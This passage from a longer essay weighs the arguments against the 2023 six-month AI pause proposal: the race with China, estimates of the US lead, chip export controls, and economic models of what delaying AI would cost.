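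Ackman also conceded much of the case for a pause. On 30 March he shared a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky and wrote that "in a sane world, we would slow development" until we could be assured that AI was aligned with humankind. Business Insider's *Bill Ackman warns pausing AI development will help the 'bad guys'* (2023) quotes the tweet, in which he added with regret that nobody could trust America's enemies to use AI well if they developed it first. He therefore accepted FLI's aim and something close to its condition for ending the pause, and objected only that waiting was too dangerous for America. His reasoning would support a pause if America's rivals were too far behind to exploit one, or would join it.

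Eric Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". Prakash reports no estimate from him of the size of the benefit. Schmidt wanted everybody to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails, and he preferred to leave the work to industry because he expected government to respond clumsily. He also feared a "race to the bottom", in which companies would rush out products they did not understand. A race between countries can produce the same haste, and he did not explain why it would be safer than a race between companies.

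Two years later, Schmidt was more worried about that. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire. They argued that rivals would respond if one country tried to build a superintelligence, and might sabotage the attempt. Ackman had cited the Manhattan Project as a reason to hurry.

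In *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole wrote that advocates of a "unilateral halt" had not considered how it might erode America's existing advantages. FLI had asked every laboratory to stop and wanted the pause to include all key actors, so the halt would have been unilateral only if China refused to join. As a reason to expect bad faith in agreements, the three cited the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War and raced ahead with developing them. They concluded that good actors with AI would be needed to block bad ones.

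The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme violated a treaty that had no inspections, and it shows why such a treaty may be worth little. But the United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty, and few people think this weakened it in the Cold War. The Soviet Union gained no evident advantage from its weapons, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 Soviet citizens. AI is a harder case because companies as well as armies can use it every day, so a country that cheated on a pause could benefit immediately.

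### The Senate hearing

On 19 April 2023, the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity heard three witnesses on the military uses of AI (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, brought up FLI's letter. He thought the greater risk was to pause while "near-peer competitors leap ahead", and asked whether other countries might stop too and what would happen if only America slowed down.

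Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that works extensively for the US government, focused mostly on other countries. He thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to arrange. He also found it unclear how the United States would use the time. He wanted democracies to keep their lead, but he never said that a six-month pause would end it, and he thought safety rules would help them keep it.

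Matheny preferred to slow China down directly. He pointed to the export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and called for strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also suggested research into sabotaging AI progress elsewhere, such as by poisoning rivals' training data.

When another senator asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny said the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to "get their cybersecurity together" so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. He thought new cyberweapons and bioweapons would most likely come from models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. On this view, training a more powerful model in an insecure laboratory may help China more than waiting would, much as Soviet spies gained from the speed of the Manhattan Project.

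Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the armed forces, was much more hostile to the pause. He asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", except that America would have ceded the advantage. His bigger concern was that Chinese AI might become the standard for the world. China had said that generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not enable the overthrow of the state.

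The third witness, Josh Lospinoso, ran Shift5, which works on the cybersecurity of weapons systems. He called a pause impracticable and expected adversaries to continue regardless. In his view, America would then fall behind in cybersecurity and military applications and give up its leadership on ethics and norms.

The pro-technology outlet Pirate Wires covered the hearing under the headline *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense* (Gorrell, 2023). The headline accurately reflects the mood at the hearing. The article mentions that Matheny wanted the government to license AI development but omits his argument for a pause. Sankar and Lospinoso also accepted some regulation, and Sankar asked the Defense Department to spend at least 5% of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". None of these positions is libertarian, and two of the three witnesses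 sold technology to the military.

The critics relied on different premises, as the table shows.

| Critic | China would not stop | Six months would narrow the lead | Leadership decides how people use AI | No agreement was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackman | Stated, of "enemies" | Stated, by the full six months | Stated | Implied by his distrust |
| Schmidt | Implied | Implied | Not in these remarks | Not addressed |
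| Orrell, Thierer and Meserole | Assumed in "unilateral" | Stated as a possibility | Stated | Supported by the Soviet example |
| Matheny | Implied | Not stated | Stated | Stated |
| Sankar | Implied | Stated | Stated | Not addressed |
| Lospinoso | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied by "impracticable" |

### How far ahead America was in 2023

None of these critics said how large the American lead was, although the argument depends on it. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter issue on American AI policy, said that anyone citing China as a reason not to regulate should first establish how large the lead is and whether the regulation would slow innovation at all.

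The most detailed public answer came that summer in *Foreign Affairs*. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to put China's large language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The article was about regulation in general, but a lead of that size would easily have survived a six-month pause.

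They thought press coverage had exaggerated China's successes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0 in 2021 with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, which impressed Forbes. But WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and more parameters do not improve a system without matching increases in data and computing power. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and users who later tried it found that it made mistakes in basic maths and translation. Prakash reports that Baidu lost $3 billion in market value after the launch.

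Chinese laboratories also depended heavily on foreign chips and research. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia, and only three that used Chinese chips. Much of China's progress came from reproducing and adjusting research published abroad. Toner and her colleagues compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

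Chinese developers also faced regulation. One chief executive joked to Jenny Xiao that Chinese models were not allowed to count to ten, because that would include eight and nine, and censors are sensitive about the year 1989. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data, which is very hard with text collected from the whole web. Sankar saw China's political rules as a threat to the world, but they also held back the Chinese companies.

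The estimate of two or three years came from conversations, and Toner, Xiao and Ding acknowledged that Chinese AI might yet improve. Their evidence was still better than what Ackman or Schmidt offered. The three also recalled that American officials had based Cold War policy on a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who signed FLI's letter, made a similar point by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He thought the American AI industry was probably years ahead of any other country's. In his view, Americans had built the atomic bomb for fear of Germany and the hydrogen bomb for fear of the Soviet Union when neither rival was close, and were now making the same mistake about China. He is right about Germany but wrong about the Soviet Union, which tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, only three years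 after the United States.

### What six months would have cost

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute answered the worry about other countries by saying that a six-month pause "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" That is true if the lead was two or three years, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a rival can narrow the gap without catching up.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that a six-month pause in training would erase a real lead, since the laboratories would keep improving their methods in the meantime. If a pause that short would cut into OpenAI's lead, he wrote, "the lead wasn't worth much." He was thinking mainly of OpenAI's lead over other companies, but the reasoning also applies to countries. He thought a longer pause was different and needed careful thought.

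His remark about the value of a lead is too simple. A lead of a few months is worth little if AI improves steadily and rivals soon get everything the leader has. It could be worth a great deal if the last few months before a very powerful system is built decide who controls it, or if the leader plans to use those months for safety work, as in Scott Alexander's surgical pause.

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the follower's methods. Suppose that America leads by 12 months and stops for six, and that China does not stop. If China advances independently, it gains the full six months and the lead falls to six. But if half of China's progress depends on copying the leader, and there is nothing new to copy, China advances only three months' worth and the lead falls to nine. In general:

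*remaining lead = original lead − length of pause × (1 − share of progress that depends on copying)*

The next table applies the formula to a six-month pause and three leads. The longest lead is in the middle of the range Toner, Xiao and Ding reported, and the shortest is close to one estimate for the end of 2026.

| Lead before the pause | No progress depends on copying | Half depends on copying | All depends on copying |
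|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 24 months | 27 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | China leads by 3 months | Level | 3 months |

The middle column may make the pause look better than it should. A follower 12 months behind could copy the leader's finished work for the full six months without running out. China would slow down at once only if its developers copied the newest results or built models mainly in response to new American ones. There is some evidence for the second, since Toner, Xiao and Ding thought both WuDao 2.0 and Ernie Bot were responses to American breakthroughs. The first column probably makes FLI's proposal look worse than it should, because it is based on a complete stop to American progress.

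### Whether the leader would win anything

FLI also argued in the FAQs that nobody "wins" by developing AI systems that are extremely powerful, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. If a system escapes human control, it makes little difference which country built it. Max Tegmark, who runs FLI, made the same claim when he called the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race.

This challenges the premise that whoever leads in AI decides how it is used, because it denies that people would control the AI. In his tweet about a sane world, Ackman wanted assurance that AI was aligned with humankind, which assumes that the systems might not do what people intend. But he also feared what enemies would do with AI, which assumes that the systems will obey whoever owns them. Both dangers can be real, in which case racing reduces the risk that a hostile government will have the best AI but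 raises the risk that nobody will control it. The choice then depends on which risk changes more, and neither Ackman nor FLI tried to estimate that.

FLI's claim that nobody wins is also stronger than its proposal needed. The claim applies to systems much more advanced than GPT-4. A model only slightly more capable than GPT-4 was unlikely to escape anyone's control, as Mowshowitz accepted, and a country could certainly have gained from it, for example through better software and intelligence analysis.

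Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the opposite belief spread in American policy circles. Its adherents thought human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever reached it first lasting dominance. If so, even a small lead would be valuable. But a sudden arrival would also make an accident more likely, because it would leave little time to find the system's faults.

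Miller objected to judging the question from an American point of view. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and he thought its AI companies were imposing a risk of extinction on the other 96% without their consent. He had taught online courses for a university in Shenzhen, and imagined that his students there would be appalled by this. A critic could answer that those students have even less say over what their own government does with AI.

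### Whether China would have agreed

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later gave China as one of his reasons for not signing. He said a pause by the signatories alone would be no use because the whole world would have to stop, and he wondered who would have monitored it.

This was the critics' strongest argument. No Chinese laboratory offered to join a pause, and Matheny was right that nobody had a way to check whether one had stopped. But no government asked China to join, so the evidence that it would have refused is indirect. The Chinese government had reasons to dislike systems it could not control, and at the British AI safety summit in November 2023 it signed a declaration that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm. However, signing a declaration is much easier than stopping a training run, and the American government was not proposing to stop any training runs either.

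The difficulty may not be permanent. Matheny asked the Defense Department to invest in controls inside AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without security safeguards. He meant them as a defence against adversaries, but they might also help two countries check each other's compliance. An agreement would also need few parties. Gregory and Hammond argue in American Affairs that only the United States and China can now bring together the talent, data, energy and computing power that frontier AI requires. An agreement between the two would therefore cover nearly all of the frontier, though it would still have to hold despite their distrust of each other.

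### The gap since DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems at length before answering. Anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. R1 surprised many Americans who had thought China was much further behind. DeepSeek's progress was already visible a month earlier, when its V3 model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives V3 and GPT-4o composite scores within a point and a half of each other.

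The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the date its weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had come out.

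Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see beforehand. The difference suggests public tests make open models look better than they are. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

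These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 estimate of two or three years, which was based on researchers' impressions, but the gap has clearly narrowed. AI also advances more in a month now than it did then, so a three-month gap in 2026 may be a bigger difference in ability than it sounds.

It is less clear how much of China's progress still depends on copying. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers then went more than two months without an important new model. Many people took this as proof of the accusation. The commentary presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as the counterexample, since its developer, Moonshot, improved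 the model despite the new defences. Moonshot also attributes the success of its earlier K3 to original design. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on distillation, but they may still depend on it in part, and Moonshot could have gathered useful data before the defences went up.

Sankar's fear about a standard AI for the world also looks different now, because the best model that anyone can download is Chinese even though there was no pause. By Raschka's measure, it is about three months ahead of the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo. The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, while Moonshot and DeepSeek give theirs away.

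### Chip controls

The United States has followed Matheny's advice more closely than FLI's, trying to slow China without slowing itself. Its greatest advantage is computing power. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%.

The 2022 controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but left a large gap. As Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed out, a Chinese laboratory could still legally rent the same chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close the gap in November 2026, when it announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

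*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will pass them on, but exempts many American-owned buyers. The rule's effect will depend largely on how officials interpret "significant" and how many licences they grant. The rule is a few weeks old, so nobody can yet measure its effect on Chinese models.

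Export controls are an awkward remedy for a libertarian because they let officials decide who may buy a product and what a foreign customer may do with it. That is much more intrusive than a voluntary pause by a few companies. Yet someone who opposes a pause because of China has a strong reason to support export controls. The controls could also make a pause safer, since a longer lead would let American laboratories pause for longer without being overtaken.

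### What a narrower gap means for the argument

Ackman's warning is more persuasive now than when he wrote it. The United States could pause for six months with little harm if it led China by two or three years, but not if it led by three months, unless nearly all of China's progress depended on copying or China paused too. If the United States paused alone for six months today, a Chinese model might well be the best in the world by the end.

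American laboratories did not pause in 2023. They raced for three and a half years with far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, and for most of that time the US government restricted China's supply of chips, but their lead still shrank. Refusing to pause was therefore not enough to preserve the lead, although critics of the pause had usually written as if a pause were the main threat to it.

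The critics can reply that the lead would be even smaller, or gone, if America had paused. That is possible, but in the illustration a six-month pause shortens the lead by six months at most. The loss could be much smaller, because the faster America moves, the more China can copy through stolen models, distillation and published research. If China catches up mainly in these ways, the security that Matheny asked for in April 2023 would protect the lead better than speed. He thought the need for that security was the best reason to pause.

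## What people would lose if AI arrived later

Even if China had joined the pause, people would have waited longer for any gains in health, income and knowledge that the next models could have brought. Economists count these forgone benefits as a real loss, just as the owner of a shop that stands empty for six months loses half a year's rent. The owner knows how much rent was lost, but the losses from delayed technology are harder to see. When a patient dies in May of a disease that faster research would have made curable by then, statisticians record a death from the disease, and nobody attributes it to the delay.

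Daniel Castro told James Pethokoukis in an interview for Faster, Please! that policymakers fear headlines about accidents with driverless cars even if the cars reduce accidents overall. He expected them to stay hesitant until they also feared headlines about the opportunity cost of delay.

Unseen losses from a delay are also easy to exaggerate. Estimating them requires knowing what the technology would do, how much of that depends on the paused work, and how long the delay would last. In 2023, critics of the pause wrote mostly about what the technology would do.

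### What the critics promised

Pethokoukis wondered how the previous three years would have gone if somebody had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s. Nobody knew then that a pandemic was coming, so his example shows how a pause can do unforeseen harm. But he chose a technology he already knew had succeeded. An opponent could choose thalidomide, a sedative that harmed thousands of babies in countries that approved it quickly, while the American regulator held it back.

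In his other example, a pause in atomic research in the 1930s might have prolonged the Pacific war into 1946. Historians still disagree about how much the bomb did to end that war. The same research also created the danger of nuclear war.

Pethokoukis's greater hope was for higher productivity, or output per hour of work. American productivity growth slowed about half a century ago, beginning what he calls the Long Stagnation. He thought generative AI might end it and make the country wealthier, healthier and more resilient. His main fear was that the letter's precautionary thinking would one day lead to a permanent pause before anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

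In their AEI post, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole mentioned early diagnosis of strokes, heart attacks and cancers at the Cleveland Clinic, and new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. They also called the cost of generating and storing energy "arguably the most important constraint to human flourishing" and thought AI might be about to lower it dramatically. They said AI was already making fission reactors more efficient and would be essential to running fusion reactors safely.

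So far, AI's most visible effect on energy has been to increase demand for it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that American spending on building power facilities rose 6% in a year, probably in part to supply data centres. Spending on other nonresidential construction, apart from data centres, fell 13%. Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, describes the investment surge as a boost to the economy that has also provoked heated opposition. This does not refute a prediction about fusion, which may take decades to check, but the three critics did not explain why cheaper energy would depend on having a successor to GPT-4 six months sooner.

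Bloomberg Opinion gave the largest figure. Its editors wrote that AI might be contributing more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. That number almost certainly comes from a 2017 forecast by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which gave $15.7 trillion as the most that AI could add to world output in 2030. PwC attributed $6.6 trillion of this to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more and better products. The forecast covered all kinds of AI, and PwC made it before OpenAI released the first GPT.

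Even if PwC was right, a six-month pause would have put only a small part of the $15.7 trillion at risk. If AI's contribution grew in a straight line from nothing in 2017 to that amount in 2030, it would rise by about $1.2 trillion a year, and delaying all AI by six months would leave the world about $600 billion poorer in 2030. That is a large sum, but it is about 4% of PwC's figure, and FLI's pause would have delayed only the benefits that needed a model stronger than GPT-4.

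### Six months or for ever

The signatories replied that the Future of Life Institute wanted an "AI summer", in which people would keep using GPT-4 and everything built on it. This was a reasonable answer for the near term, because most companies had hardly begun to use GPT-4 in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz also expected the pause to slow progress very little, in which case people would lose little from the delay.

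Orrell, Thierer and Meserole conceded that many breakthroughs they hoped for would take years to develop, deploy and adopt anyway. This weakens their case if hospitals are the bottleneck, since a hospital that needs five years to adopt a tool gains little from a newer model this year. But a slow process does not always make up for a delay at the start. If a new drug needs ten years of trials and a pause means AI finds it six months later, patients also get it six months later.

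People would still get nearly all of AI's benefits after a six-month delay, but would never get them after a permanent halt. Pethokoukis's argument therefore depends on how likely a short pause is to become a long one. If there were a 1% chance that FLI's pause would last an extra 50 years, the expected delay would double from six months to a year. At 10%, it would be five and a half years, nearly all of it due to the possible extension, which FLI had not asked for.

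### A break-even calculation

One can compare the lives lost by delaying AI with the lives saved if it arrives more safely. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic clear.

1. Advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths worldwide.
2. A six-month pause would delay it by the full six months and so cost 3 million lives.
3. Human extinction would kill 8 billion people.
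4. The pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 million divided by 8 billion. That is 0.0375 percentage points, or about one chance in 2,700.

In general:

*break-even cut in risk = deaths prevented per year × length of delay ÷ lives at stake*

| What changes | Lives that the delay costs | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 million | 0.0375 points |
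| The pause delays advanced AI by only two weeks | 230,000 | 0.003 points |
| AI would prevent every death, not a tenth of them | 31 million | 0.39 points |
| The pause lasts ten years | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| 100 billion future people count as well | 3 million | 0.003 points |
| The pause raises the risk by 0.01 points | 3 million, plus an expected 800,000 from extinction | None, because the pause only does harm |

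The threshold is low if you already think the danger is large. For someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, the pause needs to reduce that risk by only about one part in 270 to be worthwhile. If they put the chance at one in a million, even eliminating the risk would not justify the pause on these grounds.

Nobody can measure a change of 0.0375 points in the risk of extinction, so the calculation cannot show whether FLI's pause would have passed the test. But the result depends more on whether the pause lowers or raises the risk than on the exact number of deaths. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the pause lowers the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, perhaps through a hardware overhang. The expected reduction is 0.02 points, less than the 0.0375 required, so the pause fails even though it is more likely to help than to hurt.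 It would pass if the calculation included the 100 billion future people.

The sum also counts all deaths equally. Most people who die of disease are old, while extinction would kill everyone, including children. If AI gave each patient it saved another 20 years, but the average person lost 40 to extinction, the threshold would fall by half. A cure for ageing would raise it again, because patients would then gain far more than 20 years.

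### Future generations and people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked on this trade-off for more than 20 years. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a case for haste that goes well beyond anything Pethokoukis wrote. If people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars, and each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion worthwhile lives. To a utilitarian who wants to maximize total wellbeing and does not discount the future, hardly anything would seem more urgent than faster technology.

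Bostrom, by contrast, concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so humanity would lose at most about 1% of the future by waiting ten million years, and it would lose as much from a one-point rise in the chance of extinction. By that standard, a six-month pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least a twenty-millionth of a percentage point.

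The answer changes on what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which holds that only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, count morally. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills people, but not because it prevents future people from being born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who held this view would have to give speed more weight, since people alive today may die before the benefits arrive.

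In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, not to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

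This result is striking but says nothing about a short pause, because it leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom's next model includes it. Safety work lowers the risk each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best time to wait is:

*wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rates before and after superintelligence are *m₀* and *m₁*, and *ln* is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is the best choice in the model. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives no wait for a starting risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and more than nine years for 50%.

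The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. To give people 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom assumes that a constant 2.5% of them die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old age. At that rate, the same formula raises the wait for a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years. That is too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumed death rate.

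Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, while a better quality of life after superintelligence favours an earlier launch. He also thinks that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy and comfortable people. In most of his models, the best delay is no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high.

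Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, and then to make slower progress. In his models, the best choice is therefore often to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years. The pause FLI proposed in 2023 would have come earlier, during the stage when this plan calls for speed. Bostrom also writes that a pause can backfire by coming too early, if people decide it was pointless and refuse to stop later when it would help.

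Bostrom does not think these models support any particular policy by themselves. In a preface posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis, focused on reducing existential risk, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". His two papers are therefore compatible. The 2003 paper, which strongly favours safety, is the better guide for readers who care mainly about future generations.

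### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for faster growth. He starts from the value Americans put on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Suppose a year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. The expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should go ahead. If the chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should stop.

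As people get richer, they value a year of life more, and at some point the benefits of AI no longer justify the danger. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should then use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. At the same annual risk, people should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

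In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk they should accept.

| Gamma | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones considers a gamma of 1 or less unappealing, because it would justify any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited consumption. At higher values, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the risk worth accepting, while halving the death rate raises it greatly. Longer lives and extinction are, he writes, "in the same units". If he is right, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole made a much better argument by citing medicine than Bloomberg's editors did by citing trillions of dollars.

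Jones's model doesn't show whether to wait six months, either. He notes that spending on safety might lower the risk, in which case it could be best to delay AI until the risk is as low as it can get. Houlden (2024) extended the model to study how long a pause should last. When he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that some pause is optimal in certain cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than his table allows.

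Other economists would accept almost no risk of extinction. Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, discussed a paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who put the acceptable chance below one in 100,000 if people are as averse to risk as research suggests. By their estimate, even a rational society with much less aversion would give up more than 90% of its consumption to avoid the danger. Pethokoukis objected that small changes in unprovable assumptions lead to different recommendations, and that AI might help with other threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. The first objection is fair, and it applies equally to models that favour speed. He still thought a large federal programme of AI safety research might be warranted, as he had written in a 2023 book.

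### Learning from use

Delay also postpones the discovery of harms that people find mainly by using a technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans examined proposals to hold AI back until regulators understood its dangers. He found that whether to delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. For example, nobody can be sure from laboratory tests whether AI will replace workers.

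Gans's argument is much weaker when a mistake is permanent. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, explains that people can act on what they learn only if they can withdraw the AI or repair the damage. Jones cites a related result by Todd Lensman and Daron Acemoglu, who signed FLI's letter. They showed that slower adoption can be best when some of the harm is irreversible. Gans's model is also about adoption, which FLI wanted to leave alone, so regulators could have gone on learning from millions of people using GPT-4 during the pause.

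Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, examined the letter's four questions in the slides *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* and published an article with the same main title in the Canadian Journal of Economics in 2024. He regards AI as a possible general purpose technology, like the steam engine or the computer. The makers of such a technology and the industries that use it help each other improve, so delaying the technology could slow many other industries.

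Goldfarb also gives a reason to expect less from AI. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth expand. Economic growth may then depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. If AI makes software almost free, but nurses can still care for only so many patients, productivity may rise much less across the economy than it does in software.

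Goldfarb answers the letter's question about automating all the jobs with "Wrong question!" He would ask whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time, and whether they can share income fairly. He also doesn't assume that automation must increase inequality. Computers seemed to help workers for 50 years, yet inequality rose, and AI that automates rare and well-paid skills might reduce it. His slides end with open questions, including whether AI will improve productivity much at all, and without knowing that, nobody could reliably estimate what people would lose from a pause.

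### What AI has delivered since 2023

By November 2026, Furman could see signs that AI was raising productivity, but he called them "debatable and not large". His better-known figures measure the effects of spending money on AI rather than using it. With the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These effects are small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment.

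In July, he had roughly estimated that AI might have added half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said most companies had not yet used AI on a large scale, some had become less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% had succeeded and gained a lot. He expected the others to follow, raising annual productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5%, though not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

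These figures allow a rough estimate of what a six-month delay would have cost. If the whole half point built up evenly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, six months' worth is about 0.07% of American output, or a little over $20 billion a year, about $70 for each American. If growth does rise by a full point, starting six months late would cost about half a percent of output, or $170 billion a year at the economy's present size. Both sums are for a delay to every use of AI, so they are too high for what FLI proposed. They also leave out anything that GDP doesn't measure, such as the value people get from a free chatbot.

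Other economists disagree about how much AI has done, but few report a large effect on the whole economy. In a Hoover Institution (2025) interview, David Deming of Harvard presented evidence that generative AI had already raised American labour productivity. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that he could find no "AI miracle" in the data for 2024 and 2025, and that the figures for 2026 looked worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the effect on total productivity growth has been small so far. They think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread, but that large and lasting gains are likely.

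In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) disputed Paul Krugman's claim that AI does nothing for most people, citing rising employment and wages in construction, among other benefits. A pause might have delayed some of those jobs, but in an economy near full employment many of the workers would have found other construction work.

The productivity gains Pethokoukis hoped for have not yet arrived, although the laboratories never paused. This makes the loss from a short delay look smaller than the critics suggested. It doesn't show that people would have lost nothing, because a pause would also have delayed any gains that arrive in 2030.

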